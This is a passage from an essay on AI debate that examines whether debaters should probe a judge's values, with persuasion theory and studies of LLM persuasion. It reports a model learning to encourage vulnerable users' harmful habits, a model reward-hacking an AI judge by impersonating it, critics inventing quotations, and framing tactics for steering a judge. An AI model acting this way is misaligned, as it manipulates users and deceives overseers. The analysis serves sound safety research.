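Training can also teach a model which signs to look for in an individual. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave the rest appropriate advice.

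That model picked up cues already present in the conversation. A debater could learn to ask questions that draw out such cues, since training would reward an early question that leads to more wins just as it rewards a good argument. Training can teach the debater which kinds of judge exist, how common each is and what persuades them, but the debater has to find out during the debate which kind it is facing.

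### Four ways to probe

Suppose a city with a fixed health budget can either open a walk-in clinic in its poorest district or run a citywide programme to find and treat high blood pressure. Debater A argues for the clinic and debater B for the programme. B can argue that the programme prevents the most strokes for the money, or that it is fair because poorer residents are the most likely to have untreated high blood pressure. B doesn't know which argument the judge would find more convincing.

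B might start with a leading question: "Surely the city should get as much health as it can for its money?" The judge replies, "Of course, other things being equal." B has learned almost nothing, because nearly anyone would agree. If 90% of cost-minded judges and 80% of fairness-minded judges say yes, a yes raises B's estimate of the probability that the judge is cost-minded from 50% to only 53%. B would have learned more from a no, which would have lowered the estimate to 33%, but few judges say no.

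A forced choice between principles is harder to answer with mere politeness. B asks whether it is better to prevent ten strokes spread across the city or six in its poorest district. The judge says, "Six, probably, if those people have nowhere else to go," which reveals both a preference for fairness and the reason for it. But the question is conspicuous. The judge may wonder why B asked it, and A also reads the answer.

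B can also probe the judge by trying out a framing instead of asking a question. Suppose B spends a speech on the cost of each stroke prevented, and the judge comments, "I follow the numbers, but who misses out?" In its next speech, B drops the cost argument and argues that the programme reaches people who never see a doctor. A trial framing is also an argument, so B loses less of its turn than it would with a question. But the judge's response is harder to interpret, because the judge might have accepted the cost framing if B's figures had been more convincing.

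Finally, B can make a small concession that invites a reply: "I accept that the clinic would help the people who have waited longest." The judge may answer that this matters a great deal, or that waiting is not a reason in itself. Either reply helps B choose its next argument. The concession may also make B look candid, but it gives A a point to repeat.

### Probing without asking

If the rules banned questions, B could still try framings and make concessions, then watch what the judge does. Economists study a similar problem called Bayesian persuasion, in which an informed sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver, who then acts. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers a sender who can't ask the receiver anything. The receiver also consults a private source, such as a review site, and the sender sees only whether the receiver buys.

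Their sender varies the strength of its message from weak to strong and records how often the receiver acts at each strength. This frequency changes in steps, each at the strength where one signal from the private source stops being enough to change the decision. The height of the step shows how common that signal is. The sender can find the steps by repeatedly halving the range it searches, then choose its messages accordingly.

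This takes many rounds. Vurankaya and Topcu prove a bound on the sender's average loss from not knowing the source, which shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about sixteen times as many rounds. A debate may have only three rounds, so the method is better suited to a debater that meets the same judge hundreds of times than to one that meets a new judge.

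With so few rounds, a debater has to rely on one or two responses from the judge, which can mislead it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people who rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. They sorted 84 of these records into two groups. One group of 44 people ended up about 4 points closer to the model's position on average. The other 40 moved about 44 points, with a large early shift followed by a partial return. If a debater's framing gets no reaction, it may have chosen the wrong one, or perhaps no framing would have persuaded the judge. If the judge's credence jumps, some of the gain may disappear by the end of the debate.

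A debater might also practise on a simulated judge. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), a sender can test messages on a simulation of the receiver before sending the real one. The sender either has a fixed number of tests or gives up some of its payoff for each one. Receivers in the model differ along one scale, such as scepticism, and each test shows whether this receiver falls above or below some point on it. Three well-chosen tests could narrow eight levels of scepticism down to one. Such tests use none of the debater's turns, but they are only as accurate as the simulation, and building one for a particular judge requires already having information about that judge.

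### The value of a probe

A debater deciding whether to probe doesn't know the judge's type θ, such as "cost-minded" or "fairness-minded". After a probe, the debater sees a response y and updates its belief about θ. It then picks a framing f, which wins with probability w(f, θ). The probe takes up part of a turn, and losing that part lowers the debater's chance of winning by c.

Value of probing = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) × max<sub>f</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ | y) w(f, θ) − max<sub>f</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ) w(f, θ) − c

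The first term is the chance of winning if the debater waits for the response and then chooses the best framing. The second is its chance if it chooses the best framing without probing.

Decision theorists call this the value of information, a standard quantity that Raiffa and Schlaifer set out in 1961. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help AI assistants decide when to ask a user a question. The assistant estimates how likely each possible preference is, considers how the user might answer, and asks only if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the burden on the user. A debater could run the same calculation using its chance of winning instead of the user's satisfaction.

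Suppose B thinks the judge is equally likely to be cost-minded or fairness-minded. In this invented example, a framing that matches the judge's type wins 70% of the time, a mismatched one wins 40%, and a neutral account of what the programme does wins 56%. The assumption that a matched framing does better has some support. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, found that an automated persuader did better with human participants when it took their beliefs and concerns into account.

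Without a probe, B should use the neutral framing, which wins 56% of the time. Guessing the judge's type would win only 55%, the average of 70% and 40%. If B knew the type, it would win 70%, a gain of 14 percentage points over the neutral framing, and no probe can add more than that. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies the same quantity, under the name expected regret, to people's decisions to ask for clarification.

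Now suppose B's probe identifies the type correctly 80% of the time, whichever type the judge is. B uses the framing that the response suggests and wins with probability

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

The probe adds 8 points to B's chance of winning. If B loses 3 points by probing instead of arguing, the net gain is 5 points. If a probe is right with probability q, B's chance of winning after following it is (40 + 30q)%. With the 3-point loss, the probe is worthwhile only if this exceeds 59%, so it must be right more than about 63% of the time. Even if probing lost B no points, a probe that is right less than about 53% of the time would be useless, because B would do better to ignore the response and stay neutral.

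The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as three variations show.

| Situation | Best chance without probing | Chance after probing | Gain after the 3-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 56% | 64% | +5 |
| B is already 80% sure of the judge's type | 64% | 64.3% | −2.7 |
| Framing matters less: matched wins 60%, mismatched 50% | 56% | 58% | −1 |
| Half of judges never react visibly to a trial framing | 56% | 59.5% | +0.5 |

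When B is already 80% sure, a response that confirms its guess doesn't change what B does, and one that contradicts it lowers B's confidence to 50%, so B uses the neutral framing. B therefore has little reason to probe a judge who has volunteered hints about their values. In the last case, B can't tell a judge who rejects its framing from one who never reacts, so its guess is right only 65% of the time.

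A probe in a debater's last speech wastes space, because the debater has no chance to use the response. In the short human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, even a question in the second round might have come too late. Some probes also take up more space than others. A forced choice might use a fifth of a 750-character speech, whereas a trial framing that suits the judge may need no extra space.

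### Naive and strategic judges

The example assumes a naive judge, who answers B's question sincerely. A strategic judge considers how B will use the answer, and may decline to answer, answer falsely, or say something that fits either type.

If every judge answered at random, B would learn nothing and use the neutral framing. Its chance of winning would be 53%, the original 56% minus the 3 points it loses by using a turn to probe. If only some judges answer at random, B gains from probing as long as they make up less than about 56% of judges, assuming the rest answer correctly 80% of the time.

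However, a strategic judge wouldn't always hide their views, because they want a good verdict and some answers lead to better evidence. A judge who cares about fairness, for example, may want B to say who would receive treatment. Revealing this concern is risky only if B can use it to win without giving the judge the information they need, so the judge has to decide whether a truthful answer would draw out that information or help B withhold it.

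### When asking gains a persuader nothing

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under certain assumptions, a persuader who asks a strategic listener about their type and tailors what it reveals to the reply can do no better than one who gives every listener the same information.

In a simpler version of the health budget debate, again with invented numbers, the blood pressure programme has a benefit score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The persuader wants the judge to fund the programme whatever the score. An easygoing judge funds it if they expect a score of at least 60, and a sceptical judge needs 80. The two kinds of judge are equally likely. Before seeing the score, the persuader commits to a rule for what it will tell the judge.

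If the persuader knows that the judge is easygoing, it recommends funding whenever the score is above 20. Scores between 20 and 100 average 60, so the judge agrees, and the programme gets funded 80% of the time. If the judge is sceptical, the persuader recommends funding only when the score is above 60. Those scores average 80, so the judge agrees, and the programme gets funded 40% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of judge, the programme gets funded 60% of the time. The persuader can achieve this with naive judges by asking them which kind they are.

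The plan would fail if judges answered strategically. An easygoing judge who answers truthfully gets a recommendation that is only just worth following. If the same judge claimed to be sceptical, they would hear "fund it" only for scores above 60. Programmes recommended on that basis would average 80, well above what this judge requires. Every easygoing judge would therefore claim to be sceptical, and the persuader's success rate would fall to 40%.

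The persuader can do somewhat better without asking. It gives every judge a strong recommendation for scores from 75 to 100 and from 40 to 45, a weak one from 45 to 75, and none below 40. The average score is 80 after a strong recommendation and 60 after a weak one. Sceptical judges fund the programme only after a strong recommendation, which happens 30% of the time, while easygoing judges fund it after either, which happens 60% of the time, so the average funding rate is 45%. By the theorem, no set of questions and tailored replies can beat this with strategic judges. Asking is therefore worth 15 percentage points to the persuader with naive judges and nothing with strategic ones.

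Kolotilin and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a persuader does no better with a questionnaire than with the best single disclosure rule. They treat the questionnaire as a menu of disclosure rules from which the listener picks one by answering. For any fixed way of using one of these rules, the listener's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against their type. Each type picks whichever line is highest for them, which produces a convex curve. This curve must lie between the payoffs from learning nothing and from learning everything, and a single rule, the same for all types, can reproduce any such curve. The curve also determines the persuader's payoff, so that single rule gives the persuader the same payoff as the menu.

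### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem assumes that the listener chooses between two actions, that payoffs are linear in a single number describing the world, and that this number is independent of the listener's type. Both parties start with the same beliefs about the number. The persuader controls what the listener learns about it, commits to a disclosure rule in advance, and cannot offer payment.

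Several of these assumptions fail in a free-text debate. Debaters don't bind themselves to a disclosure rule before they see the evidence, and they can mislead as well as stay silent. The judge also gets information from an opponent. The judge and the debaters rarely start with the same beliefs, since the debaters have usually read material that the judge hasn't. On a value question, a single number may not capture what matters, because a judge concerned with cost wants to know how many strokes the programme prevents, while one concerned with fairness also wants to know which people it protects.

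The theorem also provides no protection against framing, because it assumes a listener who responds only to what a message implies about the world. Describing the same facts in different terms has no effect on that listener. B's advantage in the earlier example may come partly from its choice of words, which could sway even a judge who understands why B is asking.

A factual debate with a plain verdict for A or B comes closer to the theorem's conditions. In the published supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that the result still holds with nonlinear payoffs if the world has only two states, such as "A is right" and "B is right", and the listener has two actions. It can fail with three or more states. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for listeners for whom paying attention also takes effort, so it is relevant to judges who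 skim.

Asking can help the persuader, even with a strategic listener, when the listener has more than two actions. In the supplement's three-action example, a persuader does strictly better by offering a menu of rules than by using any single rule. The persuader gives the easier-to-persuade listener extra detail that helps them choose between the two lower actions. In return, this listener accepts a rule that leads them to take the highest action, the one the persuader wants, slightly more often. The harder-to-persuade listener has no use for the extra detail, so each listener picks the rule meant for them.

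*Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) shows that a persuader who gives every type the same information may get as little as 1/n of the best achievable payoff when there are n types. This is a worst case, and the persuader in the model still commits to its rule in advance. But a judge who reports a credence chooses among many numbers instead of two verdicts, so the two-action theorem does not rule out a gain from asking.

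## Can AI systems find out a listener's views and use them?

AI systems can use a listener's views well once they have them, but leading models up to early 2025 rarely asked for the views they needed. This gives limited reassurance about interactive debate, because people often volunteer their views, and in 2026 researchers trained a small model that opens most conversations by asking about the listener's concerns.

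### A game that requires asking

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game called MindGames to test whether people and AI systems can find out what someone knows and wants, then use it to persuade them. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the speed of AI development, the safety of AI systems and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. Each is assigned likes and dislikes. The persuader may withhold facts but not misstate them, and wins if the target ends up choosing the persuader's favourite proposal.

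Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The persuader can win by disclosing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes AI systems less safe, which the target dislikes. But a persuader who discloses everything loses, because the target also learns that B speeds up development and increases public trust, and so switches to B.

The target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal given its preferences and the facts it had. It answered questions about both but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see this information from the start in one version of the game and had to ask for it in the other.

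Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, the persuader must disclose two, must avoid two, and can safely mention the other five. A persuader who discloses n facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, when n is six. The researchers used a higher baseline of 10%.

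When the target's views were hidden, human persuaders won 29% of games, while o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, did no better than the baseline. When the views were visible, o1-preview won 78% of its games and humans won 22% of theirs. The model could work out what to disclose, but it didn't collect the information it needed. The language models asked about everything relevant in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for humans. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for humans. The humans' success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight, while the models did about equally well whether they sent one message or eight.

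Small changes to the task made a large difference to o1-preview's win rate. In trials of 20 games each, it won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when the rules made it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing. Weaker models also asked more questions under these changes, but didn't win more often. So o1-preview could use the answers but didn't ask for them without prompting. A debater's failure to probe unprompted is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with better instructions or training.

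### Human targets volunteer their views

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, the human targets played a role with assigned likes and dislikes. In another, the human targets acted on their own views, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won.

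| Target | Human persuader, views hidden | o3, views hidden | Human persuader, views visible | o3, views visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned views | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When the program's views were hidden, o3 did about as well as a persuader choosing facts at random. It disclosed 5.3 facts per game, and disclosing that many at random wins about 7% of games. Humans asked more questions than o3 (6.1 versus 4.7) and disclosed 2.5 facts. They won 29% of games, whereas disclosing two or three facts at random would win 2–5%, so they were using what they had learned.

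With human targets, o3 won more often than human persuaders whether or not it could see the targets' views, but the difference was statistically significant only when it could. With role-playing targets, o3 asked about their views only 0.4 times per game when those views were hidden, compared with 2.2 times when it could already see them, so it doesn't seem to have been asking in order to learn them.

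People made up for this weakness by volunteering information. For example, a target might reveal that they value the environment by asking which option would do most for it, without the persuader asking anything. Moore and colleagues divide the task into drawing out the target's views and working out which facts to disclose. o3 was poor at the first but good at the second, so it had more to gain than human persuaders from talkative targets. These models seem to have benefited more from what listeners volunteered than from the chance to ask questions. This is a problem for interactive debate, because its rules encourage judges to explain their doubts to both sides.

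Volunteered views explain only part of o3's success. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen given the facts disclosed in each conversation with a role-playing target. When views were hidden, it would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of games, while people chose it in 51%. Goodwill may explain part of the gap. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person could oblige the persuader without losing anything. A debate judge has less reason to oblige a debater. But o3 also tried to change what targets cared about, in one case by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

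The 94% success rate comes from very few games. The researchers excluded unfinished games and those in which the target's first choice didn't match their stated views, which left 146 of 422. o3 won 17 of the 18 games in which it could see the target's views, and 10 of the 23 in which it couldn't. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed the exclusions, but the finding that o3 outperformed human persuaders when views were visible held up.

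### Newer models plan and ask better

Both o1-preview and o3 are old models by late 2026, and newer ones have done well on related tests. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending the characters from room to room. For example, a model could make a character believe that a clock was still in the cupboard by moving it while the character was out. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat human participants. Both models and people were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

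These tasks, like MindGames, required planning around what others know, but they didn't require asking questions. The 2026 paper *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* comes closer, because a player who doesn't know what a container holds has to ask a teammate. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they couldn't reason before answering, but the best models were nearly perfect when they could. Noticing that one fact is missing and asking a cooperative teammate for it is easier than discovering a judge's values without arousing suspicion. Still, o1-preview's failure to ask, which held it back, now looks like a limitation of particular models and prompts.

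### Persuaders trained to model their listener

Developers can also train a persuader to track what its listener thinks. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) does this without having the persuader ask questions. The model lists three likely objections to its claim. A separate classifier then estimates from the conversation how strongly the listener agrees with each objection, and the persuader receives these estimates before it writes. Reinforcement learning rewards the persuader when the listener's agreement with the claim rises.

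The listeners were language models told to start out opposed to the claim. A persuader with only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) moved them by 17.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the much larger GPT-4o moved them by 12.5. Training was essential, since the small model gained nothing from information about the listener before it was trained. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same kind of information, its average effect on one listener model rose only from 10.2 to 11.7 points.

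This seems to conflict with MindGames, where untrained models did far better when they could see the target's views. The difference in tasks may explain this. A persuader in MindGames who knows the target's views can calculate which facts will persuade the target, but in an open argument, a persuader can know a listener's objection without knowing how to answer it.

Han and colleagues also replaced the estimates with the listener's actual answers. With the listener used in training, this raised the average effect only from 19.2 to 19.4 points, so a persuader that could infer views from the conversation had almost nothing to gain by asking. This may depend on knowing the listener, because with a different listener model, Llama 3.1, the same persuader moved opinions by 11.3 points on average, less than the 12.9 for a version trained without any estimates. A version built on another small model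 did better with unfamiliar listeners. A debater could therefore find it harder to infer a new human judge's views than the headline results suggest.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader that asks its listeners questions. Each simulated listener has a profile that includes a reason for resisting persuasion. For example, one listener holds a firm belief and wants evidence, while another dislikes pressure and responds better to having a choice. The persuader sees only the conversation, not the profile.

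During training, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener after each reply, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They used the listener's probabilities of answering yes and no to calculate a belief score and reward each turn:

B = average over the three questions of [P(yes) − P(no)]

Reward for the turn = (B after the turn − B before it) / 2

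A second reward depended on the listener's final decision and on another model's rating of the persuader's strategy. The persuader never saw the belief scores in the conversation. With both kinds of reward, a four-billion-parameter model got full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% without the turn-by-turn reward. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models given only instructions, reached 25.8%.

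The trained model asked an open question about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its first turns. It then asked fewer questions and began proposing detailed plans and requesting a commitment, though nobody had told it to work in this order. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar pattern without this training.

Liu and colleagues did not test a version of the trained model that couldn't ask questions, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed to the success rate. Their simulator also favours this approach, because different profiles call for different arguments and listeners become more resistant to pressure and repetition. The skill transferred to listener models that were absent from training, with success rates of 75% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The result shows that training can produce this behaviour, but all the listeners were AI systems, so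 it may not work equally well on people.

A judge who reports running credences during a debate would openly provide a signal much like the one these researchers had to extract. Developers could reward a debater for each rise in the judge's credence.

### Conversation helps persuaders more than personal data do

Experiments with human listeners suggest that an AI system becomes only a little more persuasive by knowing personal details in advance, and gains more from being able to hold a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them.

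To measure the effect of conversation, the researchers had some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures don't isolate the benefit of adapting to a listener, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and so also gave the model room for more facts and arguments.

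The effect of personal data was much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of providing it:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' views and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a second model on the same kinds of data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

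Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Participants in the comparison group could still explain their views during the conversation, and the model could respond. The result therefore shows that receiving views in advance adds little, but not that a persuader would do equally well if it never learned them.

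The model's choice of strategy mattered more. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, while deep canvassing asks about the listener's experiences and discusses them without judgement. A judge who lacks information may be easier to sway with a mass of claims than with a carefully chosen framing. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

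*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) initially seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal data. In the study, 900 people debated an assigned side of a social or political question for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The details did not detectably help human opponents.

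That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't show what the personal details contributed. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper called this difference significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) explains that a calculation error had affected the result. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The researchers now advise caution about crediting personalisation for GPT-4's advantage.

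This correction removes most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Each GPT-4 condition had only about 150 participants, so the results are compatible with a large benefit from personalisation or almost none. The much larger UK experiments detected a small benefit. Other differences may also matter. Salvi and colleagues used demographic details and a five-point agreement scale, and their participants had to argue for a side they might not believe in.

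*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, however many personal attributes it used. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a demographic group believe, or that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that another group of researchers had found personalisation effective when they used participants' stated political preferences, and suggests that such methodological differences may explain the conflicting results. A judge's stated reason should be more useful than their age or party. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave models such reasons and still found only a small gain, so better data alone doesn't guarantee a large effect.

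None of these trials measured what a judge reveals in a debate. Participants rated their agreement with political positions, and the researchers did not score whether participants reached a correct answer. The effect on a few people could also have been larger than the average gain of half a point. In a close debate, even a small shift could change the verdict.

### What models learn from training against a judge

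*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model that Google DeepMind's researchers trained without an opponent to solve maths problems for an AI judge. Its scores rose while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from a critic that wasn't taking part. About 90% of its answers contained such impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

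The researchers also tried a weaker judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the model learned to add statements such as "The judge is convinced". These statements contained no mathematics, but the judge's assessments became superficial and echoed the model's reasoning.

With a critic present, the model solving the problems no longer impersonated in this way late in training, and the judge's performance stayed much more stable. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words curbed this. With the weakened judge, critics also invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Instructing critics to confirm correct solutions made little difference, because they were rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution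 was wrong.

During a debate, the debaters received no questions, comments or running credence from the judge that they could adapt to. The judge read the exchange after the last turn, and the researchers collected eight independent verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These scores affected the models only through training.

The judge never changed, so the models could reuse what they learned about it. In an additional experiment, the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. Gains in reward carried over to new problems better when the model learned from the judge's verdicts than when it was marked against the correct answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

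If the judges vary and comment between rounds, a debater may instead learn to start by asking questions. Liu and colleagues trained a persuader with varied listeners, and it learned to do this.

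## When a question turns on values, do debaters need to know the judge's?

Often they do, because the best answer to such a question can depend on what the judge cares about. But the way a debater asks about the judge's values can change the judge's answer.

### The best answer can depend on the judge

In the science fiction debates, an answer counted as correct if the question's writer had marked it as correct, so debaters and judges had to work out what the writer meant by an ambiguous question. Michael and colleagues point out that when people bring their own questions to a debate system, the meaning of an ambiguous question depends on the judge's situation, reasons for asking, values and goals. Besides inferring these from the judge's remarks, debaters could get them from a user profile or ask about them. Michael and colleagues suggest that the rules might let debaters do this before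 they commit to an answer.

Imagine a debate about whether a patient with advanced cancer should accept more chemotherapy, with the patient as judge. Suppose patients who accept live for 14 months on average, much of it in hospital or recovering from side effects, while those who decline live for nine months, mostly at home and in less pain. One judge would put up with a great deal to attend a daughter's wedding in a year. Another watched a parent die in hospital and wants to avoid the same end. The first should probably accept and the second decline, even if they agree on every medical fact. A debater who knows nothing about either judge may spend a whole speech proving that the 14-month figure is reliable, which neither judge doubts.

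The debater who argues for chemotherapy is therefore the honest debater in front of the first judge and the dishonest one in front of the second. Neither debater can tell which role it has until it learns something about the judge. If both could ask first, they might recommend that the second judge decline chemotherapy, and then debate which kind of home care would be best.

Real patients differ in this way too. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* (Wong, Prince and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 933 people on dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys, about the care they would want if they became very sick and couldn't speak for themselves. About 48% preferred care that relieved pain and discomfort, 19% preferred care that extended life, and 32% were unsure. If these patients were the judges, a debater who assumed they all preferred comfort would be right about fewer than half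 of them.

Debaters need to know both the judge's values and the judge's situation. Among the patients who preferred comfort, 78% would still have wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation if they had to choose at the time of the survey. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the question about comfort concerned a future serious illness. But a debater who heard only that comfort mattered most to the judge, and assumed the judge would refuse resuscitation now, would usually be wrong.

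A debater can sometimes avoid asking about the judge's values by giving a conditional answer, such as "If being alive in a year matters most, accept. If time at home matters most, decline." The judge can then apply their own priorities without revealing them. This works well when the question depends on one or two considerations. With three considerations that could each go either way, a complete answer would have to cover eight cases, which is hard to fit in a 750-character speech. Conditional answers also require judges to know their own priorities, and about a third of the dialysis patients were unsure of theirs.

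### Committing the judge to a framing

Michael and colleagues also warn that debaters who gather this information could manipulate the judge. A debater might persuade the judge to commit to a framing that leads to an answer that goes against the judge's own interests or violates wider moral or epistemic norms.

In the chemotherapy debate, the debater who argues for declining might ask the judge with the engaged daughter, "Would you agree that nobody should spend their last months as a patient?" The judge thinks of drips and hospital food, and agrees. The debater then compares the options only by how many days the judge would spend as a patient. When the judge brings up the wedding, the debater replies that the judge has already said what matters most. The judge declines treatment and probably misses the wedding. Every factual claim in the debate is true and the judge answers sincerely, but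 the question leaves out what the judge cares about most.

A framing can also suit the judge and still be wrong. If the judge is deciding for a father who can no longer speak for himself, a debater might persuade them that the question is what the family can cope with. The judge may be content with the answer even though it ignores what the father wanted.

### How wording and order change an answer

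*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how people form preferences, including work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. This research suggests that people often construct a preference when asked, based on the framing and whatever comparison is at hand, instead of reporting one they already have. Their answer can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. For example, a patient might choose the gentler of two treatments but give the one that extends life a higher score when rating each separately.

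In *End-of-Life Preferences*, Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023) tested the effect of wording on almost the same choice as in the chemotherapy example. They asked 801 UK adults to choose between care that relieved pain and care that prolonged life. Under neutral wording, 84.1% chose comfort. Other participants saw the same two options, but the comfort option began "I would like to exercise my right to refuse treatment" and the other began by accepting care. Only 65.4% of them chose comfort. The participants were 34 years old on average and were imagining an illness, so people who face the decision may have firmer views.

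In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated a set of psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. In one, participants chose how to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. They were more willing to gamble when the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths rather than as lives saved. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations, a moderate effect. A debater could use this effect by telling a patient that three in ten people die within a year of some treatment, instead of saying that seven in ten survive.

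The order of questions mattered too. Participants were 0.30 standard deviations more willing to admit North Korean reporters to their country if they had first answered whether North Korea should admit theirs. The usual explanation is that people who have claimed a right for their own side feel obliged to grant it to the other. A debater could exploit this by getting the judge to endorse a principle, then presenting its answer as an application of that principle.

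Another of these experiments shows why the size of such effects should be interpreted with care. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said that the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues report a difference of 1.96 standard deviations for their version, which would mean a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the share of people who wouldn't allow the speeches and the share who would forbid them. This seems too large for an effect of wording alone, and may partly reflect how they scored the answers.

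Klein and colleagues found no effect from showing people a flag or a picture of banknotes before they answered political questions. The judge is therefore probably more at risk of being swayed by what a debater asks, and in what order, than by incidental cues.

### Do people stick to a view they have stated?

After making a choice, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with a failing plan once they have invested in it. So if a judge had barely thought about comfort before a debater asked about it, stating a view might make the judge hold that view more firmly.

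The effect of past investment can be small. Klein and colleagues asked people to imagine having a ticket to a football match on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were only slightly more inclined to go (by 0.27 standard deviations) than those who imagined getting it free. A judge's passing remark is a smaller investment than a ticket, but two debaters hear it and can quote it back.

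Two recent experiments recorded people's leanings before they decided, but neither shows whether stating a leaning strengthens it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants' early leanings predicted the control group's choices in 29 of 30 tasks, but this would also happen if people already knew what they wanted. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who received advice stated a non-binding preference beforehand, and neither AI nor human advice changed what they did. Stating a preference may have made them harder to persuade, or the advice may have been weak. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison group never stated a preference beforehand. A better test would randomly assign people either to state a view or to keep it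 to themselves before the same conversation.

### When an AI system does the asking

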